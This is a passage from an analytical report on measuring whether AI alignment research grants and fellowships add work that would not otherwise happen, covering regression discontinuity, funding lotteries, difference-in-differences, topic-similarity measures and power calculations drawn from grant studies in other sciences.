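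The "no donation" forecast allows for other funders stepping in, but not for what those funders would otherwise have done with their money. Because the deadline is fixed, work that the donation only speeds up can count in full. For one proposal, on checking how AI models were trained, most of the forecast gain comes from finishing prototypes early enough for someone to adopt them before the end of 2028. Research that would not have existed without the donation counts for nothing if nobody adopts it.

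The forecasts may not be accurate enough to measure such small differences. For that proposal, FutureSearch put the chance of success without a donation at 11%. Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, put it at 28% after finding favourable evidence that FutureSearch's tool had missed. This gap of 17 percentage points is larger than the 16 points FutureSearch expected full funding to add. The 16 points could still be right if the tool was too pessimistic by the same amount at every level of funding.

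FutureSearch reports that its tool has beaten off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions. At the end of 2028 anyone will be able to check whether these 18 projects succeeded, but each will have received only one amount of money. Testing the differences between funding levels would take many more proposals at each level, and even then the donors would have chosen which to fund.

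## Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones

Rejected applicants provide the most direct evidence of what applicants do without the grant. No funder appears to have published a comparison of funded and rejected applicants for an alignment call, so the measured results below come from grants in other sciences. The closest attempt is a survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) of people who attended conferences on effective altruism, a movement that has funded much alignment research. They compared how attendees and other people changed over time, but did not use the conferences' admission decisions.

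### Why a plain comparison misleads

Suppose a funder scores proposals from 0 to 100 and funds those scoring 70 or more. Over the next two years, funded applicants spend an average of 15 months on alignment and rejected applicants spend 5. The ten-month gap combines the effect of the grant with the effect of whatever made reviewers prefer the funded applicants.

Difference-in-differences removes any fixed difference between the groups by comparing how much each one changed. Suppose the winners spent nine months on alignment in the two years before the call and the losers spent three. If the winners' total then rose by six months and the losers' by two, the estimated effect is four months. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the grant. That assumption could easily be wrong, because reviewers look for people who are about to do something good.

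### Regression discontinuity

An applicant who scored 71, just above a funding cutoff of 70, is probably much like one who scored 69, and a different reviewer might have ranked them the other way around. Regression discontinuity uses this similarity to estimate a grant's effect in four steps.

1. Record each applicant's score, X, and the cutoff, c, which is 70 here.
2. Choose a bandwidth, h, which is how far from the cutoff an applicant can be and still count. With h = 5, the evaluator keeps scores from 65 to 75.
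3. Plot the outcome against the score, and fit one straight line to the rejected applicants and another to the funded ones.
4. Read off both lines at the cutoff. The jump from one to the other is the estimated effect.

A single equation does steps 3 and 4 together, using only applicants within h of the cutoff:

Y = a + τD + b(X − c) + gD(X − c) + e

Y is the outcome, and D is 1 for funded applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The rejected applicants' line has slope b and equals a at the cutoff. The funded applicants' line has slope b + g. τ is the jump between the two lines at the cutoff, and e is everything else that affects the outcome. If the cutoff is a score of 70, and the rejected applicants' line reaches 8 months there while the funded applicants' line starts at 11, τ is 3 months. The rest of the ten-month gap could exist because the funded applicants were better or because grants did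 more for people with high scores. The design cannot separate these explanations, because it estimates the effect only for people near the cutoff.

Widening the bandwidth adds people to both groups, but it makes the groups less alike and the result more dependent on the fitted lines having the right shape. A careful evaluator therefore reports the result for several bandwidths.

Funders often make exceptions to the cutoff. If crossing it raises an applicant's chance of a grant from 20% to 80%, the jump in the outcome reflects only 60 additional grants per hundred applicants. The evaluator therefore divides the jump by 0.6, so a jump of 3 months becomes an effect of 5 months per grant. This method, called a fuzzy design, works only if crossing the cutoff changes nothing else that affects the outcome.

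The method also fails if reviewers who know the cutoff raise their favourites' scores to reach it. An evaluator can look for this by counting applicants at each score. A shortage at 69 and a surplus at 70 would suggest that someone had raised scores. This check doesn't work if reviewers only rank proposals, because each rank then has one applicant. The evaluator can also compare what applicants on either side of the cutoff published before applying. A grant can't change those earlier publications, so a jump in them at the cutoff means that the groups already differed. Finally, the evaluator can run the analysis at false cutoffs, such as 65 or 75, where there should be no jump.

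Some calls don't have a usable cutoff. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* examines a fellowship programme at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where staff can depart from the reviewers' recommendations, and concludes that regression discontinuity does not fit many science funding systems. The method may not fit the Alignment Project either. UK AISI told applicants that each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, so there may be no single ranking of the 101 finalists.

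### Lotteries among near-tied applicants

A funder can get stronger evidence by choosing at random among the borderline proposals, after reviewers have accepted the clear winners and rejected the clear losers. If 40 proposals are nearly tied for the last 20 grants, chance alone decides which 20 get the money. The evaluator can then compare the average outcomes of the funded and rejected groups without fitting any lines or assuming anything about the scores.

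A lottery also estimates the effect of funding across everyone in the draw, including people well away from the cutoff if the funder treats a large group as tied. The Nigerian business competition that McKenzie studied worked this way. But a funder has to choose a lottery before making awards, whereas an evaluator can apply regression discontinuity to old records.

### Small effects on output, larger ones on careers

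Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied two decades of applications for the NIH's standard research grants. Because the NIH funds mostly in order of score but makes exceptions, Jacob and Lefgren used a fuzzy design. A grant worth about $1.7m led to roughly one extra publication over five years, a rise of about 7%. They thought the effect was small partly because researchers who missed out found money elsewhere. If so, one publication may be a fair estimate of what an NIH grant added, but it understates the difference between having $1.7m and having no funding. In Chile, Benavente and colleagues (2012) used the same kind of design and found that grants increased the number of publications but not their quality.

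A Dutch programme that gave €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates had a cleaner cutoff, because every winner scored higher than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
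| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it, but Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations. An evaluator who counted only papers would have concluded that the grant had no effect, even though it changed who became a professor. The usual checks also supported the funding result. The two groups had similar records before they applied, and later funding did not jump between other neighbouring ranks.

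Part of the gap arose because near-miss applicants stopped applying. Most of those who stopped were still in academia and in the country but didn't enter the later competition for mid-career grants. The near-miss applicants who did enter won about a quarter of the time. If near-miss applicants had entered as often as the winners and kept that success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%, which would close just under a third of the gap.

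Rejection can change what applicants work on, so comparing funded applicants with rejected ones may mismeasure additionality. If rejection convinces a physicist that she has no future in alignment, she may do less alignment research than if she had never heard of the call. The gap between funded and rejected applicants would then overstate how much research the call added.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated the Dutch comparison on a much larger scale. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early winners to keep winning. Most of the programmes had no strict cutoff, so the team estimated one and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it.

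Among all applicants, 26% of early winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of early losers. Close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference of about three percentage points before rounding. Nearly three-quarters of the gap among all applicants therefore seems to come from differences between the applicants. The remaining three points are uncertain because only 1,699 people were near the cutoff. The team estimated a chance of about 9% that early winners had no real advantage.

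The effect was weaker at Canada's national health research funder. This may be because it offers bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out, which narrows the gap between them and the winners.

RoRI also tested the idea that early rejection makes researchers better. Among people who applied again, those who had narrowly lost the first time had more highly cited work, probably because rejected applicants tend to reapply only when their research has gone well. Near-miss applicants as a whole, including those who never reapplied, had no such advantage. A survey of people who reapply to MATS would have the same bias, because it would leave out everyone who gave up on alignment or found a job in it.

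### When the losers gain too

Preparing a proposal can change a researcher's work even if the proposal is rejected. She has to read about the subject, settle on a plan and find collaborators, and she keeps what she learned, the plan and the contacts.

Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin tried to measure this in *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* (2019), using data from Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative research. They followed 775 scientists who made 255 applications between 2008 and 2012, 45% of which won funding. To estimate the effect of applying, they matched each applicant to a similar scientist who had not applied, chosen from 25,715 researchers at Swiss universities. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed between the five years before the application and the five years after.

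Applicants' publications rose by about 54% relative to the matched scientists (0.43 on a logarithmic scale). Winning added only about 3% (0.034), with a margin of error from a 5% fall to a 13% rise. Applicants also began to draw on journals further from their earlier reading, whether or not they won. But the money made winners 17 percentage points more likely to publish with their co-applicants.

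The 54% figure is probably too high. Scientists tend to apply when they have a promising project and time to work on it, and matching on past publications can't control for that. The gain is also much smaller on simple averages. Applicants' output rose from 32.5 papers in five years to 37.6, while the matched scientists stayed at just over 30, a relative gain of about 16%. The logarithmic figure gives more weight to people whose output fell close to zero, and some of the matched scientists may have been winding down their research. Ayoubi and colleagues accept that selection could have inflated the effect, but not that it could explain all of it.

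They could not use regression discontinuity as a check. Sinergia graded proposals from 1 to 6, funded everything above a 4 and nothing below it, and sent the 4s to a second round that produced no ranking. Comparing only proposals graded 3 or 4 gave similar results.

Sinergia applications require little paperwork beyond the science, which may make them unusually useful to applicants. The first stage of the Alignment Project required even less, with two statements of up to 500 words and a short budget. UK AISI said each of the 101 finalists would then spend four weeks developing a full proposal with a research sponsor, a specialist the institute assigned to help. If the application effect is real, it should be largest among those finalists, including the 41 who were not funded.

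### How the measured gap shrinks

An invented example shows how other funders and the application effect each reduce the gap between winners and losers. Over two years, applicants close to the cutoff would spend 4 months on alignment if they neither applied nor got any grant. Writing the proposal adds 2 months, and a grant from any funder adds 12. One in three of these applicants could get an equivalent grant elsewhere.

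- Winners spend 4 + 2 + 12 = 18 months.
- Losers average 4 + 2 + 12/3 = 10 months.
- The estimated jump is 18 − 10 = 8 months.

Money adds 12 months for someone with no alternative, but the jump is only 8 because a third of the losers found money anyway. For a funder that wants to know what its award changed for these people, 8 is the right answer. (The jump misses the work of anyone whom the other funder turned down to pay for a loser.)

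The effect of the whole call is different from the jump at the cutoff. Without the call, the same people would have averaged 4 + 12/3 = 8 months. The call therefore gave each winner 10 extra months and each loser 2, and the jump of 8 is the difference between those gains. If all 740 or so of the Alignment Project's rejected applicants had gained 2 months, their total gain would be 1,480 months, compared with 600 for the 60 winners. A study of the cutoff would leave out the 1,480 months.

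Discouragement has the opposite effect. If rejection led each loser to do 3 fewer months of research, the losers would average 7 months and the jump would grow to 11, even though the call would have done nothing more for the winners and would have left the losers worse off.

Rejected alignment applicants now have more funders to try, so a study of the 2025 applicants might find a smaller gap between funded and rejected applicants than a study of the 2015 call would have, even if the money was equally useful to both sets of winners. For example, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* took applications until 31 October 2026 for funding, office space and computing power in San Francisco or Berlin.

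If a study finds no gap, the evaluator needs further evidence to work out why.

| Possible reason for finding no gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The work would have gone ahead on existing resources | Rejected applicants did the proposed projects with no new grant |
| Other funders stepped in | Rejected applicants' papers thank another funder |
| Applying helped both groups | Both did more alignment work than similar people who never applied |
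| The study was too small | The margin of error includes effects worth paying for |
| The evaluator chose the wrong outcome | Careers or topics changed, but the number of papers did not |

Either of the first two reasons would be bad news about the grants, while the third would be good news about the call.

### What a study of the Alignment Project could detect

The Alignment Project is the obvious candidate for a first study, but it is small. A standard calculation gives the smallest effect that a comparison of two groups would probably detect:

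Smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

The answer is in standard deviations of the outcome, which measure how much the outcome varies between people. The numbers of funded and rejected applicants are n₁ and n₀. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of passing that test when the effect is real.

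For the 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists:

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) = 2.8 × 0.203 = 0.57

For the 60 winners and all 740 or so rejected applicants:

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/740) = 2.8 × 0.134 = 0.38

If the outcome is whether an applicant is working on alignment 18 months later, and about half are, the standard deviation is 0.5. A difference of 0.57 standard deviations is then about 28 percentage points, and 0.38 is about 19. The smaller comparison would detect an effect only if the grants changed a great many careers. The Dutch grants raised the chance of winning a mid-career grant by 16 points, or about 0.42 standard deviations. A study with 60 winners and 41 losers would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

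Effects on publications would be even harder to detect. Among the Swiss applicants, the standard deviation was 27 papers over five years. If alignment researchers varied as much, one extra paper would be 0.04 standard deviations, and a study would need more than 11,000 people in each group to detect it. If earlier output explained half the variation in an outcome, adjusting for it would lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.57 to 0.40 standard deviations.

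These figures assume that the outcome varies equally in both groups, that one applicant's result does not affect another's, and that the evaluator can trace everyone. They also come from plain comparisons of averages, which do not adjust for whatever made reviewers prefer the winners. This problem is worse in the larger comparison, because most of the 740 did not reach the shortlist.

Regression discontinuity would remove much of that bias but make the estimate much less precise. If the finalists had a single ranking, and the evaluator fitted separate lines to the 60 funded and the 41 rejected, the smallest detectable effect would double to about 1.1 standard deviations. The estimate depends on where each line ends, and a line fitted to evenly spaced ranks is twice as uncertain at its end as in the middle. A lottery would have avoided bias from the reviewers' preferences with less loss of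 precision. If the institute had chosen 30 winners outright and drawn the other 30 at random from the remaining 71 finalists, a comparison of the 30 drawn with the 41 not drawn could have detected an effect of 0.67 standard deviations.

An evaluator could also use the first stage, which cut more than 800 applications to a shortlist of 101. Comparing the shortlist with the next 101 applications could detect an effect of at least 0.39. But only 59% of the shortlist won a grant, so if grants were the sole cause, their effect would have to be at least 0.39/0.59 = 0.66 to be detectable. The evaluator also couldn't attribute an effect to the money alone, because everyone on the shortlist was offered four weeks of expert help.

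UK AISI asked every first-stage applicant for a link to an ORCID, Google Scholar or LinkedIn profile and for up to five relevant pieces of past work. It therefore already has a starting record for both funded and rejected applicants, and much of what it needs to trace them. A follow-up eighteen months after the February 2026 announcement would fall in August 2027. Because there is no second round to add to the sample, a study would have to rely on these applicants or combine them with another funder's.

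### The proposal to pool near-miss applicants

The 2026 audit of AI safety training programmes proposed a study that would pool old application scores from several programmes. The evaluator would look up what the people just above and just below each cutoff did next. The main outcome would be whether they were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Some of the data on accepted applicants already exists. Chris Clay has collected more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 asked for help estimating how many would have entered the field anyway, but nobody seems to have taken up the request.

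Pooling cohorts across programmes helps because each programme is small. Typical cohorts in the audit had 60 fellows at MATS, 30 at ARENA and 12 to 16 at LASR Labs, and few applicants in any one cohort are close to the cutoff. A study needs about 100 people on each side of the cutoff to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share working on AI safety, and about 400 on each side to detect a rise from 45% to 55%. If each cohort supplied five people on each side, the study would need 20 cohorts for the larger effect and 80 for the smaller. The 17 programmes in the audit could supply 80 if each had usable records for about five cohorts. However, pooling would give an average across programmes and could not show which of them worked.

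Commenters on the proposal worried that even a pooled study might be too small, and that readers would take a failure to find an effect as proof that the programmes don't work. Others replied that an evaluator can test directly whether an effect is too small to matter, and that an uncertain estimate can still improve a funder's decision. Both replies are sound, but they depend on the evaluator publishing the margin of error as prominently as the estimate.

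Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that some programmes have no arbitrary cutoff. They admit everyone who passes a fixed bar, so that a cohort might have 15 people one year and 25 the next. This is less of a problem than it sounds. Regression discontinuity works with a fixed bar as long as assessors don't push borderline applicants over it, and the same commenter expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. The comment also argued that programmes exist mainly for their few best participants, whom a study of the cutoff would miss. (A later section takes up that argument.)

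MATS is harder to evaluate this way because its mentors choose their own fellows. There is no single ranking with a cutoff, and a score from one mentor may not mean the same as a score from another. An evaluator would have to compare the applicants each mentor narrowly accepted with those the same mentor narrowly rejected, but some mentors take only a few fellows. One commenter suggested checking how much scores differed when two assessors had read the same application.

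Large disagreements would make the scores less useful for choosing fellows but would make the comparison fairer, because luck would have decided more of the close cases. The audit cites some evidence that luck plays a large part. A senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers for promise and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest was initially rated "below average".

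When a commenter suggested choosing among the best applicants by lottery, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected, mainly because he thinks AI with human-level general ability is probably only a few years away, so every cohort matters. Mentors are volunteers who want to work with the strongest fellows, and a lottery might waste their time or drive them away. MATS's most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they hardly apply to the audit's proposal, which would not change how applicants are selected. Many past cohorts finished more than 18 months ago, so an evaluator could collect their results now.

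A lottery also raises a question of fairness, since the best applicant could lose by chance. Its defenders answered that the ranking of the top candidates is mostly noise, and that a programme could explain the draw before anyone applies. They also suggested giving the losers a certificate showing that they had reached the draw. Limiting the draw to close cases would meet most of the objection, because a clearly outstanding applicant would be funded without entering it.

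A study of old records needs less cooperation, but a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. To prevent this, commenters recommended publicly specifying the outcome measures and the method before anyone looks at the data. The person who classifies applicants' later jobs also shouldn't know who was accepted.

Consent may be the hardest practical problem for a study of past cohorts. People gave their details to apply for a place, not to have their careers tracked. According to the audit, programmes would need either new consent or a documented legal assessment of why they can use the data without it, and should remove names before the analysis. If only some rejected applicants agree, and those who stayed in AI safety are more willing, the rejected group will look more successful than it was and the programmes less useful. Applicants to the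 Alignment Project did give UK AISI and its partners permission to process the data in their forms, but the guidance doesn't mention research on what happened to them afterwards. For future calls, the audit suggests adding a consent box to the application form, so that applicants decide before they know whether they have won.

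## Measuring whether calls shift what researchers publish on

An evaluator who has a list of applicants can use their published papers to compare what they worked on before and after a call, without surveying anyone. If the call drew people towards alignment, their later papers should be closer to the call's subject than their earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published this test for an alignment call, so the results below come from Swedish science and engineering, American energy research, and Norwegian and Swiss funding programmes.

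### Turning papers into a number

Topic similarity is a number, computed from text, that measures how close a researcher's papers are to the subject of a call. An evaluator can compute it in four steps.

1. Turn the call and each paper's title and abstract into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest method counts each word and gives more weight to words that are rare across all the papers. Latent semantic analysis then compresses the thousands of counts into a few hundred scores, each for a group of words that tend to occur together. A paper about "neural networks" can then score as close to a call about "deep learning".
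2. Take the cosine of the angle between the call's vector, c, and the paper's vector, p: cosine = (c · p) / (|c| × |p|). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. Dividing by the lengths stops a long abstract from scoring higher just because it has more words.
3. Average the cosines of all the papers a researcher published in a year.
4. Standardise the result by subtracting the average for all researchers and dividing by the standard deviation.

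Suppose the compression left only three scores, for training methods, deception and images. The call scores (3, 4, 0), and a researcher publishes two papers in a year that score (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Every vector has length 5, so the papers' cosines with the call are 24/25 = 0.96 and 12/25 = 0.48, and her average is 0.72. If the mean across researchers is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, her standardised score is (0.72 − 0.40)/0.20 = 1.6.

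### Allowing for a moving field

A researcher's similarity can rise after a call because her whole field is moving that way. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change among comparable people who did not apply:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

A is the average similarity of applicants and N that of non-applicants, with 0 for the years before the call and 1 for the years after. If applicants go from 0.90 to 1.00 while non-applicants slip from 0.90 to 0.88, the estimated effect is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. With yearly data, evaluators usually get the same quantity from a regression:

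S = group effect + year effect + δD + e

S is similarity, D is 1 for applicants after the call and 0 otherwise, and e is everything else that affects similarity. The group effect accounts for any fixed gap between applicants and non-applicants, and the year effect accounts for changes common to both. The coefficient δ is the estimated change in applicants' similarity after the call, relative to non-applicants.

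The parallel-trends assumption is the requirement that both groups would have changed equally without the call. An evaluator can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the call, but cannot observe whether they would have continued to do so without it.

### The Swedish study

The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research spends about €58m a year, partly through targeted calls on subjects such as cybersecurity, infection biology and materials for energy. It gave the economists Mancuso and Broström its records of 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, including rejected applications. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), they used these records to test whether the calls had changed what researchers published on.

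The records covered 1,234 applications from 931 people. The foundation's panels sent about half of the applications to outside reviewers and funded 152. For each call, Mancuso and Broström identified the scientists in Sweden who were publishing in the same subject areas at the time, typically about 6,000 people. They matched applicants to non-applicants on career, publication record and topic similarity in each of the five years before the call, and followed everyone for five years after it.

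The comparisons can separate the application effect (from preparing a proposal, whether or not it wins) from the award effect (from winning).

| Comparison | What it measures if the groups are otherwise alike | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants with non-applicants | Application effect, plus the award effect for the 12% who won | 0.123 (0.02) |
| Losers with non-applicants | Application effect | 0.116 (0.02) |
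| Winners with losers | Award effect | −0.016 (0.03) |

The estimates are in standard deviations of topic similarity. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, and this was also true of unsuccessful applicants alone. Successful applicants did not move detectably further than unsuccessful ones.

The shift is modest, at 0.12 standard deviations. Applicants started about 0.7 standard deviations closer to the call than the average scientist in the pool. If the scores followed a bell curve, the shift would move someone from about the 75th percentile to the 79th.

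The finding of no award effect is fairly precise by the standards of research on grants. The margin of error runs from about −0.07 to 0.04, so an award effect even half as large as the application effect is unlikely if winners and losers were otherwise alike. Differences of about a hundredth between estimates mean little, because Mancuso and Broström matched each comparison separately. For example, when they split the losers, they got 0.118 for those the panel screened out and 0.141 for those who reached the reviewers. The estimate for all losers should lie between those two, but it was 0.116.

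Extra research can also leave the average unchanged. Suppose a winner hires two students and goes from two papers on the call's topic out of ten to three out of fifteen. The share is still a fifth, so her topic similarity may not change, although the grant has produced another paper on the topic. Mancuso and Broström tested for this and found no significant difference in the number of papers. But they estimated 0.88 extra papers for winners with a standard error of 1.47, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from two fewer papers to almost four more. The grants could therefore have added a good deal of research on the topic without changing the average.

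Unsuccessful applicants may also have found other funding, as Mancuso and Broström expect many did, so the comparison does not show what they would have done without any funding.

Mancuso and Broström liken a targeted call to a prize, which can influence people who compete for it and lose. They suggest that funders who accept this view might try less hard to control what grantees do, but this goes further than the evidence. Scientists put work into applications because some applications will be funded, and if a funder stopped caring what winners did, applicants might take the topic less seriously too.

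They also found signs that younger male winners had moved away from the call compared with losers. These winners may have nearly finished the proposed work when they applied and soon gone on to something else. But the study tested twelve characteristics at once, so some of the patterns could be due to chance.

### Whether the applicants were already moving

The Swedish pattern could also have arisen with zero additionality, meaning that the calls changed nobody's research. Suppose 100 scientists already plan to move into cybersecurity when a cybersecurity call appears. They all apply, the panel funds 12, and all 100 move into the field as planned. Applicants then move towards the call's topic more than non-applicants do, and winners move no further than losers.

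Mancuso and Broström tested for this as far as published papers allow. They found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the calls and no sign of applicants moving early. But the matching weakens these tests because it used similarity in each of the five earlier years, which would have made the earlier trends alike even if the groups were heading in different directions. The tests also can't detect unpublished work, and a project that began a year before the call might first appear in print a year after it.

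Matching also introduces regression to the mean. Applicants were much closer to the call than most scientists, so their matches had to be unusually close too. Some of those non-applicants would have been close only temporarily, perhaps because of one collaboration, and would later have drifted back to their usual subjects. The method counts that drift as movement by the applicants. In the extreme case, applicants stay where they are, non-applicants fall by 0.12, and the estimate is still 0.12. Matching on five years of papers makes this less likely than matching on one year, but probably doesn't eliminate the problem.

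The timing slightly supports a real effect of applying. The gap between applicants and non-applicants grew until about the third year after the call and then levelled off, whereas projects that were already nearly finished would probably have shown up sooner. But scientists who had planned to change topics and had not yet begun would have produced the same slow rise.

Mancuso and Broström argue that scientists have less room to propose work already under way in a targeted call than in an open one, because the funder has chosen the subject. That is reasonable for any one scientist, but across a whole country, a call can attract the few people whose existing plans fit it. Myers found that applicants to targeted NIH calls were mostly people who had already worked on the topic.

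The version since published in *Research Policy*, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reports the same pattern. Mancuso and Broström say that they "do not claim to have definitively disentangled" the effect of treatment from that of selection. That caveat is fair, because the Swedish study gives good reason to doubt that winning a grant changed the average topic of people's papers, but much weaker reason to believe that applying for one did.

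In principle, a funder could measure whether a call shifts research topics by inviting a random half of all eligible researchers to apply. People who were going to move anyway would be equally common in both halves, so any later difference in topic similarity would come from the invitations. But most people ignore invitations. If invitations raised the share who apply from 2% to 6%, and applying shifted a person's topic similarity by 0.12 standard deviations, the average difference between the halves would be only 0.04 × 0.12 = 0.0048 standard deviations. By the standard two-group calculation, detecting that difference would require about 680,000 people in each half. If the funder also offered enough help to raise the application rate by 40 percentage points, about 6,800 in each half would be enough. Adjusting for researchers' earlier papers would lower both numbers.

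An easier check would be to look for dated evidence of the applicants' plans, such as drafts, code and earlier proposals to other funders. This would miss ideas that applicants had never written down, but it could show how many of the proposed projects had already started, which is the part of the rival explanation that matters most for additionality.

### American energy research

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026), a study of American energy research, seems to contradict the Swedish study. It compared the publications of scientists who won grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation (NSF) with those of matched controls. After winning, the funded scientists' research became more similar to the topic of the grant than the controls' research did.

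The effect was largest for ARPA-E, a government agency that funds ambitious energy technology and tries to attract scientists who are new to the subject. The effect was smaller for the NSF's general calls.

The two studies can both be right, because their comparison groups differ. Popp and colleagues compared winners with matched scientists, while the Swedish finding of no award effect comes from comparing winners with losers. If the matched scientists had not applied, the two gaps contain different things:

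Winners − non-applicants = award effect + application effect + prior plans of applicants

Winners − losers = award effect + any difference in prior plans between winners and losers

Suppose the award effect is zero, the application effect is 0.05, and applicants would have moved 0.07 further than non-applicants anyway. Winners then move 0.12 further than non-applicants but no further than rejected applicants. An evaluator with no data on rejected applicants could easily attribute the whole 0.12 to the award. An evaluator could have made the same mistake with the Swedish data if the foundation had supplied only the names of its winners.

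Another difference is that Mancuso and Broström measured papers' distance from the text of the call, which the foundation wrote, while Popp and colleagues measured it from the topic of the grant. A grant's topic is usually closer to the scientist's own plans than the call is, so her later papers may resemble it even if she would have written them without the money.

The contrast between ARPA-E and the NSF is more informative than the overall effect, because both sets of winners had applied and won. But someone from outside energy research has more room to shift toward it than someone already in the field, so ARPA-E's larger effect could come from the people it chose, the way it runs its grants, or both. If a funder aims to bring in newcomers, choosing such people is part of its method. The Sloan Foundation, which paid for the research, wanted to know whether energy calls made established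 researchers change direction or attracted new ones early in their careers. The same question matters for alignment calls, since an established researcher who switches leaves other work behind.

### Targeted grants compared with ordinary ones

Comparing targeted grants with ordinary ones can show what effect the choice of topic has beyond that of the money. A team at RoRI set out to do this on a large scale with three funders: the Swiss National Science Foundation, the Research Council of Norway and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, reports that by 2025 the team had collected data on 100 targeted programmes with more than 10,000 grants and 70 non-targeted programmes with more than 80,000 grants.

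The team sorted papers into topics by who cites whom rather than by the words they use. RoRI's *Portfolios* describes a classification with more than 4,000 topics. For each grantee, the team compared how likely she was to publish on each topic before and after the grant. Many people have only a few papers on any one topic, so the team statistically adjusted estimates based on little data towards more typical values. They used the change among people with non-targeted grants as the baseline.

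RoRI published results for Norway and Switzerland in February 2026, but has not published any for the Danish foundation. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than ordinary ones. Changes were gradual and similar in size under both types of grant. The summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the study could rule out a moderate effect.

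Papers in which researchers acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' work as a whole shifted much less. The grants may have paid for a small amount of new research within large portfolios, or researchers may have acknowledged each grant in whichever of their papers suited it. An evaluator who read only those papers would probably overestimate how much the funder's grantees had shifted their research.

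This result fits the Swedish study better than the American one, but refutes neither. Both of RoRI's groups had applied for and won funding, so the comparison cancels out any effect that applying and winning had on both. The average could also hide a few programmes that changed researchers' direction, as ARPA-E may have done. RoRI found that "targeted funding" covers programmes with very different aims and designs, and concluded that the steering effect depends on the programme.

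Citation-based topics have an advantage for measuring shifts into alignment, because a researcher can change the wording of an abstract more easily than the literature she builds on. But 4,000 topics for all of science may be too coarse. If most neural network research falls into a few topics, a researcher could move from image recognition to interpretability with little change in her measured topics.

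### Running the test on an alignment call

The Alignment Project could supply most of what a study like the Swedish one needs. It has more than 800 applications, a published description of the research it wanted to fund, and links to most applicants' earlier work. The evaluator would also need a pool of non-applicants, such as other people who published at the same conferences as the applicants before the call opened in July 2025.

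The text of an alignment call needs more careful handling than that of a narrow Swedish call. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas. If the evaluator averaged equal-length vectors for the 21 areas, and the areas had nothing in common, a paper exactly on one area would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.22 (1/√21) with the average. A vague paper that touched on every area could score far higher, so the evaluator should compare each paper with each area separately and keep the highest score.

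A modern language model could replace latent semantic analysis, since it handles synonyms and context better. The evaluator would have to use the same version of the model for every year, because a change in the model could look like a change in the research. It would also help to have alignment researchers judge a few hundred papers, without knowing who wrote them or when, and compare their judgements with the scores.

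Besides averages, the evaluator should count how many of each person's papers exceed a fixed similarity score, to detect winners who do more alignment research without giving up other work.

The Swedish results allow a rough estimate of how small an effect such a study could detect. The comparison of 152 winners with 1,074 losers had a standard error of about 0.03. For 60 winners and 740 losers, it would be about

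0.03 × √[(1/60 + 1/740) / (1/152 + 1/1,074)] = 0.046

Multiplying by 2.8, as in the earlier calculation for the Alignment Project, gives a smallest detectable award effect of about 0.13 standard deviations. This is much smaller than the 0.38 for a plain comparison of averages, because following the same people over time removes most of the lasting differences between them. It is still about as large as the entire shift among Swedish applicants. With 800 applicants and thousands of non-applicants, the study could detect a smaller application effect, of about 0.07. These figures assume that alignment researchers' topics vary about as much as Swedish scientists' did and that the evaluator follows them for as long.

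The main obstacle is usually getting access to rejected applications. For other British calls, *Demystifying Funding* (Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard, 2026) reconstructs a database from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, that links calls to proposals through panel meeting outcomes. If the database identifies enough of the rejected applicants, someone could repeat the Swedish study on UKRI's calls, including any on AI, without waiting for an alignment funder to release its application records.

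### What could distort the result

The rapid growth of alignment research is probably the most serious threat, because it has affected some disciplines more than others. Suppose the call has no effect, but over three years machine-learning researchers move towards alignment by 0.30 standard deviations and everyone else by 0.05. If 80% of applicants work in machine learning but only 40% of non-applicants do, applicants will move by an average of 0.25 and non-applicants by 0.15. The estimated effect of the call would then be 0.10, nearly as large as the Swedish one.

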